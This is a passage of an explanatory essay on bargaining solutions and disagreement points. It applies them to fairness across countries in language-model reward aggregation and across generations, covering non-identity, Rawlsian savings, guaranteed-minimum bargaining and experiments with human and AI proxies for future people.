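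The 2025 study, which used only Gemma-2-2B, found many near-ties. On the ranking task with a position-weighted reward, the adaptive rule raised the average score from 0.58 to 0.61 compared with the plain average, but lowered the worst-off country's score from 0.47 to 0.45. Srewa and colleagues acknowledge that these survey data may make it relatively easy to satisfy different countries at once.

Neither study uses a disagreement point. The starting model matters only through the usual penalty for moving away from it, so training is not guaranteed to benefit every country. For Llama-3.2-3B, every country scored at least 0.450 at the start, but one scored only 0.417 after training on the average reward. At least one country also ended up worse off under the lowest-reward rule. A Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky solution with the starting model as the disagreement point would rule out both outcomes,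 at least if the developer could measure the scores accurately.

A disagreement point could also change which country gets more weight. Suppose one country's score has risen from 0.85 to 0.90 and another's from 0.50 to 0.80. The adaptive rule favours the second country because its score is lower. The Nash solution, with the starting model as the disagreement point, would give the first country six times the weight of the second, because the first has gained 0.05 and the second 0.30. The scores measure how well the model predicts a country's survey answers, and people may want a model to do something other than repeat their compatriots' opinions. The adaptive rule would seem fairer if the scores measured how well the model serves each country.

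## Future generations as parties

People who are not yet born can't make an offer, carry out a threat or even refuse an agreement, as a weak country can. Hauser (2025), in *Climate Change, Intergenerational Fairness, and the Promises and Pitfalls of Artificial Intelligence*, explains that this differs from an ordinary dilemma because the present generation makes the decisions and the sacrifices, while most of the benefits go to later generations, who can't return the favour to people who have died.

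Suppose the present generation and one later generation depend on one unit of a nonrenewable resource. The present generation uses x and leaves 1 − x, and each generation values its own use linearly. Without an agreement, a self-interested present generation uses everything, so the disagreement point is (1, 0). Any agreement must give the present generation at least 1, which requires letting it use everything. Martinet, Gajardo and De Lara (2019) give the general rule in *Bargaining with Intertemporal Maximin Payoffs* that if the disagreement point is already efficient, no other outcome leaves everyone at or above their fallback.

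Future generations benefit if the present generation cares about them, but not through bargaining. If the present's utility from consuming a share x of the resource were x + √(1−x), it would leave a quarter of the resource to the future without any agreement, and the disagreement point would be (1.25, 0.25). This is again the present's favourite outcome, so there would still be nothing to bargain over.

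An agreement can benefit both generations if the present generation was already going to leave something of value to the next. Suppose it plans to leave 10 units of capital, along with pollution that will cost the next generation 3 units. Cleaning up would cost the present generation 1 unit. If it cleans up and leaves only 8 units of capital, both generations gain 1 unit, but only because the present generation was already willing to leave 10. The philosopher John Broome proposed paying for climate policy in roughly this way in *Climate Matters* (2012).

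### Inventing a fallback

An arbitrator could replace (1, 0) with a fallback of (0, 0), as if nobody could use the resource without an agreement. The Nash product becomes x(1 − x), and each generation gets half. This fallback does not describe what would happen if talks failed, since the later generation cannot stop the present one from using the resource. The even split therefore rests on a moral claim that both generations are equally entitled to the resource.

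There will probably be more than one later generation. If n later generations are each a party, every generation, including the present one, gets 1/(n + 1). The present generation's share is 50% with one later generation, 10% with nine and 1% with 99, and it tends to zero as n grows. The Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions give the same shares.

Treating the whole future as one party would keep the present's share at half, but this is a choice of weights, like choosing whether to count countries or people. The arbitrator could also multiply each generation's exponent by a factor δ to get the next generation's. The present's share is then about 1 − δ if the future is long. With δ = 0.9, the present gets 10% of the resource and the fiftieth later generation gets 0.05%.

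Some resources grow if people leave them alone. Suppose that whatever one generation leaves unused will double before the next arrives, and that there are nine later generations.

| Rule | Present's use | Use by the ninth later generation |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | 0.10 | 51.2 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 0.10 | 51.2 |
| Egalitarian | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Utilitarian sum | 0 | 512 |

The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions are scale invariant, so they treat growth like a change of units. If ten generations share a resource and whatever is left doubles each generation, the first and poorest generation has to leave 90% of it, and the tenth gets 512 times as much as the first. The egalitarian solution lets the first generation use half, even if the number of later generations is unlimited, but it requires comparing utility gains between people who live centuries apart.

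### People who exist only under some agreements

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit pointed out that a major policy affects when people meet and have children, so after a century or two it may have changed who exists. Someone born after a policy of depleting resources can't complain that conservation would have been better for them, because under conservation they would never have been born. Parfit called this the non-identity problem.

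The same problem affects the disagreement point. Someone who will exist only if the parties agree has no utility without an agreement, so their gain is undefined. An arbitrator could set the utility of not existing to zero, but any life better than nothing would then count as a gain, even one in a ruined environment. (Kosoy's method also uses worlds without some people, but it starts from a known list of people.)

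Setting the utility of non-existence to zero also leads to odd choices. Suppose that if a resource is conserved, Clara will be born with a utility of 0.9, and if it is depleted, Dan will be born with a utility of 0.3. If they are the only parties and p is the chance of conserving, the Nash product is 0.9p × 0.3(1 − p), which is largest at p = 1/2. The Nash solution is therefore a coin toss, although conserving leads to a much better life. The egalitarian solution gives conserving only a 1/4 chance, because Dan needs a better chance of existing for his expected gain to match Clara's. Without lotteries, every policy has a Nash product of zero, because no policy can bring all possible people into existence.

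The arbitrator could instead define a party by its position, such as the people alive in 2150, whoever they turn out to be. This party has a utility under every agreement that leaves someone alive then. But if the agreement affects the size of the population, the arbitrator has to choose between average and total utility. Ten billion people with a utility of 0.6 each have a higher total than one billion with 0.9 each, but a lower average.

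### Unknown and changeable preferences

Nobody can ask people who will be alive in 2150 to compare two answers, and the AI system may influence what they come to want. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) examines whether language models' influence on people's moral views lasts for weeks and affects their real decisions.

If such influence were strong enough, the bargain would help determine its own inputs. Suppose people come to prefer formal or casual answers depending on which kind of model they grow up with. Each policy would then produce a population that approves of it. Scale invariance doesn't solve this, because it assumes each party has one utility function covering all outcomes, and here the function changes with the outcome.

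One response is to keep decisions reversible, so that later generations can retrain the model when they know what they want. This does not help with resources that the current generation has already used up. People may also prefer to bind their successors. *Binding the future boosts intergenerational sustainability* (Halali and Perez, 2025) reports an experiment on sustaining cooperation between generations, which found widespread support for letting the current generation commit later ones to keep cooperating, despite the costs. Such a commitment is easier to justify for a fishery than for an AI system's values, which later generations may have good reasons to reject.

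### Overlapping generations and just savings

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier tried to derive morality from bargains between self-interested people. He addressed future generations by observing that generations overlap. People alive today need things from their children, who will need things from their own children, so a chain of bargains connects the present with the distant future.

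Pensions show how such a chain could work. Suppose each generation can pay 1 to support its parents and 1 to preserve a resource for its children, and a pension is worth 3 to its recipients. If each generation supports its parents only when they did both, a self-interested generation gains 3 − 2 = 1 by doing both and nothing by doing neither. Hauser cites a 2003 model by Antonio Rangel in which self-interest can sustain cooperation between overlapping generations, though only under strong assumptions. Hauser also cites a later experiment that found more limited evidence for self-interest, and in which altruism and some expected reciprocity contributed to cooperation.

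The chain does little to protect people far in the future. If damage will appear only after 200 years, neighbouring generations can both gain by ignoring it. If each generation bargains only with the next over a non-renewable resource, from a fallback of (0, 0), the first uses half, the second uses half of what remains, and the tenth gets less than 0.1% of the original amount. And if people know which generation will be the last, that generation has nobody to pay its pension and so no selfish reason to support its parents. Its parents can foresee this, so they have no selfish reason to support their own parents, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier generation.

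In Rawls's *A Theory of Justice*, the parties choose a "just savings principle" without knowing which generation they belong to. Rawls first assumed they cared about their immediate descendants. He later required them instead to choose a principle they would want all earlier generations to have followed. The principle requires little saving from poor societies and more from rich ones, and it no longer requires net saving once just institutions are secure.

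Rawls did not apply his rule of favouring the worst-off to savings between generations, because the earliest generation is often the poorest and nobody can repay it for saving. The doubling example has a similar problem. If the doubling continues forever, the egalitarian solution has each generation use half of the resource, so the resource never grows beyond the original unit.

Rawls's approach avoids the problem of future generations' weak bargaining position, but it also removes the bargain, because parties who know nothing about their own position have no opposing interests to reconcile. Rawls gave no formula for the rate of saving, so an arbitrator would still have to choose one, and the present generation would have to comply voluntarily.

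### Rules for a growing number of parties

In 1983, William Thomson studied how a bargaining solution should respond when new parties arrive but there is nothing extra to share. His population monotonicity axiom requires that none of the original parties gain. Treutlein's example of a shared goal shows that the Nash solution violates this axiom. If a later generation shares the goal of one of two living groups, its arrival raises that goal's portion from half to two thirds, at the expense of the other living group. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions, the split between the two goals stays even.

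If living people have to guess what later generations will want, the Nash solution gives each group a reason to claim that those generations would agree with it, and nobody can check the claim.

Thomson showed that only the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution satisfies population monotonicity together with scale invariance and some standard axioms. Replacing scale invariance with independence of irrelevant alternatives leads to the egalitarian solution. Lensberg's consistency axiom, which supports the Nash solution, suits generations that take their share and leave. Under this axiom, if the present generation uses 1/(n + 1) of the resource, the n remaining generations have no reason to change the division they were promised.

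These axioms help an arbitrator choose a rule, but they don't determine how many generations to count. They also take each party's utility and fallback as given, so they don't solve the non-identity problem.

### Bargaining over guaranteed minimum levels

Martinet and colleagues protect later generations without making them parties. The stakeholders in their model are alive today, and each cares about one issue, such as consumption or an endangered species. A stakeholder's payoff is the lowest level that an indicator of that issue reaches in any period, so a bad year in 2300 counts as much as an equally bad year now. The stakeholders bargain over a whole path of decisions, and business as usual continues if they don't agree.

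For example, suppose a fishery can hold at most 100 units of fish. Each year the stock grows by 0.4 × stock × (1 − stock/100) and shrinks by the catch. Fishers want the highest guaranteed catch, and conservationists want the highest guaranteed stock. If the fishery starts full and the catch is constant, the stock falls towards the level at which growth replaces the catch.

| Guaranteed catch per year | Guaranteed stock |
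|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 6.4 | 80 |
| 8.4 | 70 |
| 10 | 50 |

If business as usual would destroy the fishery, the disagreement point is (0, 0). The Nash solution then guarantees a catch of 8.9 and a stock of 66.7. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution guarantees a catch of 7.5 and a stock of 75, each 75% of the best that side could get. These amounts do not shrink as the number of generations grows, because the fish renew themselves and each generation gets the same guarantee.

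In larger problems, an analyst would have to examine infinitely many paths to find the feasible set. Martinet and colleagues prove that a shortcut works when larger stocks never hurt anyone and some stakeholders always prefer lower decisions, as conservationists prefer lower catches. A further condition limits how the other stakeholders' indicators depend on the decisions. The analyst fixes the levels guaranteed to the other stakeholders, then chooses the lowest decisions that meet those guarantees in each period. Repeating this for different levels finds every efficient outcome. *Bargaining on monotonic social choice environments* (Martinet, Gajardo and De Lara, 2024) develops the general framework further.

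An agreement of this kind also survives renegotiation because, if it becomes the new fallback, no later change can make every stakeholder better off. But stakeholders might gain by delaying the original talks until their fallback improves, a possibility that Martinet and colleagues leave for future work.

The approach protects only what some living stakeholder cares about. It also ignores everything above the minimum, so one bad year can outweigh a hundred good ones. Martinet and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to say what symmetry would mean between consumption and biodiversity. A developer could still adapt the idea by having today's stakeholders bargain over standards that every later version of a model must meet, such as a minimum accuracy in a minority language.

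### Negotiators who speak for the future

Another response is to appoint a proxy to negotiate for people not yet born. *Future design* (Saijo, 2025) reviews a decade of research on this idea. The first experiment, published in 2017, used chains of three-person groups of Japanese students, with each group representing a generation. Each group had ten minutes to choose between 3,600 yen (option A) and 2,700 yen (option B) and to divide the money among its members. Choosing A reduced both amounts by 900 yen for the next group, while choosing B left them unchanged.

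In seven of the twelve chains, one member of each group, the proxy, had to negotiate on behalf of later groups but was still paid from their own group's money. Groups with a proxy chose B 60% of the time (21 of 35), compared with 28% (7 of 25) for groups without one. The proxies also seem to have persuaded others, since 54% of the other members of their groups ended up supporting B, compared with 28% of people in groups without a proxy.

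The 60 decisions are weaker evidence than 60 independent ones would be, because each group could see what earlier groups in its chain had chosen. The experiment also gave the proxies for future generations a threat that future people don't have in reality. A group that failed to decide in time got nothing, so a proxy who refused to agree could have cost the others all their money.

The result did not replicate in Dhaka, Bangladesh, where groups chose B about 30% of the time with or without a proxy. The researchers then tried a procedure in which everyone first imagined being the next generation and chose what they would want the present generation to do, then returned to their own role and chose again. If the two choices differed, the group took a majority vote. The share choosing B rose to over 80%. In Nepal, researchers tested accountability instead of proxies. When they recorded people's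 reasons so that later generations could read them, the share of sustainable choices rose from 64% to 85%.

*When money is not enough* (2026) reports two experiments, with 1,167 and 1,093 participants, in which groups sharing a resource were more likely to sustain it if they knew their decisions would affect a later generation. Moderate payments alone did not have this effect, but combining payments with this knowledge worked best.

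A proxy for future generations may not be enough if living people can't agree among themselves. *Intragenerational conflict undermines cooperation with the future* compares generations with one decision-maker to generations with three, and finds that failures to coordinate can undermine sustainability even when individuals care about the future. Treating the present generation as a single party hides this problem.

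### AI systems as proxies

An AI system could represent future generations in many negotiations at once. A 2024 article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review suggested that AI could represent groups with no voice in today's decisions, including future generations. Maruyama's *The Transformation of Environmental Ethics through Generative AI* describes a project that uses a language model as a "virtual future generation" and measures whether people's environmental views change, but does not report results.

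*The Empty Chair* (Fulay and Roy, 2025) tested a related tool in a 19-person student assembly on making a university more sustainable. A language model followed the discussion, invented people whom the assembly's decisions might affect, and raised points on their behalf. Participants agreed that this prompted discussion of missing perspectives, and some groups adopted questions about the cost to small businesses. But the invented people were typically local business owners or university staff, not people from the future. One participant warned that the tool could become a poor substitute for including a wider range of people. Researchers also can't check simulations of people not yet born against real people, as they can with simulated business owners.

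*From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) has language models act as trustees of people's long-term interests when judging policies. In one version, the model scores the effects of voting for or against a policy in five-year steps, up to 30 years ahead. An arbitrator could treat each step as a party, but many of the people affected over 30 years are already alive, so these parties would not represent only future generations.

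*AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2026), the largest test of using AI to speak for future generations, found no clear effect on behaviour. The study randomly assigned US parents to read a factual climate report, an AI-written letter from a stranger in 2050, or one written as if by their own child in 2050. Each version described a future with strong climate policy and one without. Among the 1,654 parents who read both scenarios, the letters increased empathy for future generations but did not detectably change support for climate policy. Estimated donation rates rose by 3 to 4 percentage points, but the data were also consistent with no effect or an increase of about 10 points. The letters could only persuade parents, because the imagined child had no vote or veto.

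Hauser thinks AI may do more good by designing the rules of a game than by playing in it. In the studies he reviews, adding AI agents to a game did not substantially raise cooperation above what people achieved by themselves, but AI-designed rules were more successful. In one experiment, an AI system learned how to redistribute the gains from a shared resource. When the resource was scarce, the system favoured people who contributed more, and it moved towards equal shares as the resource grew. This sustained the resource better than the human-designed rules it was compared with. But everyone in that experiment belonged to the same generation, so participants could respond to one another.

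An AI system that designs rules across generations would also need an objective. Hauser considers basing it on surveys of people's moral views or on an impartial standard that gives the future more weight than people usually do. Survey answers differ between cultures, and the unborn can't be surveyed. With an impartial standard, the designer has to decide how much the future counts, which is the same decision as choosing the exponents in a Nash product. Hauser also warns that running more AI to help later generations uses energy now and could worsen the climate they inherit.
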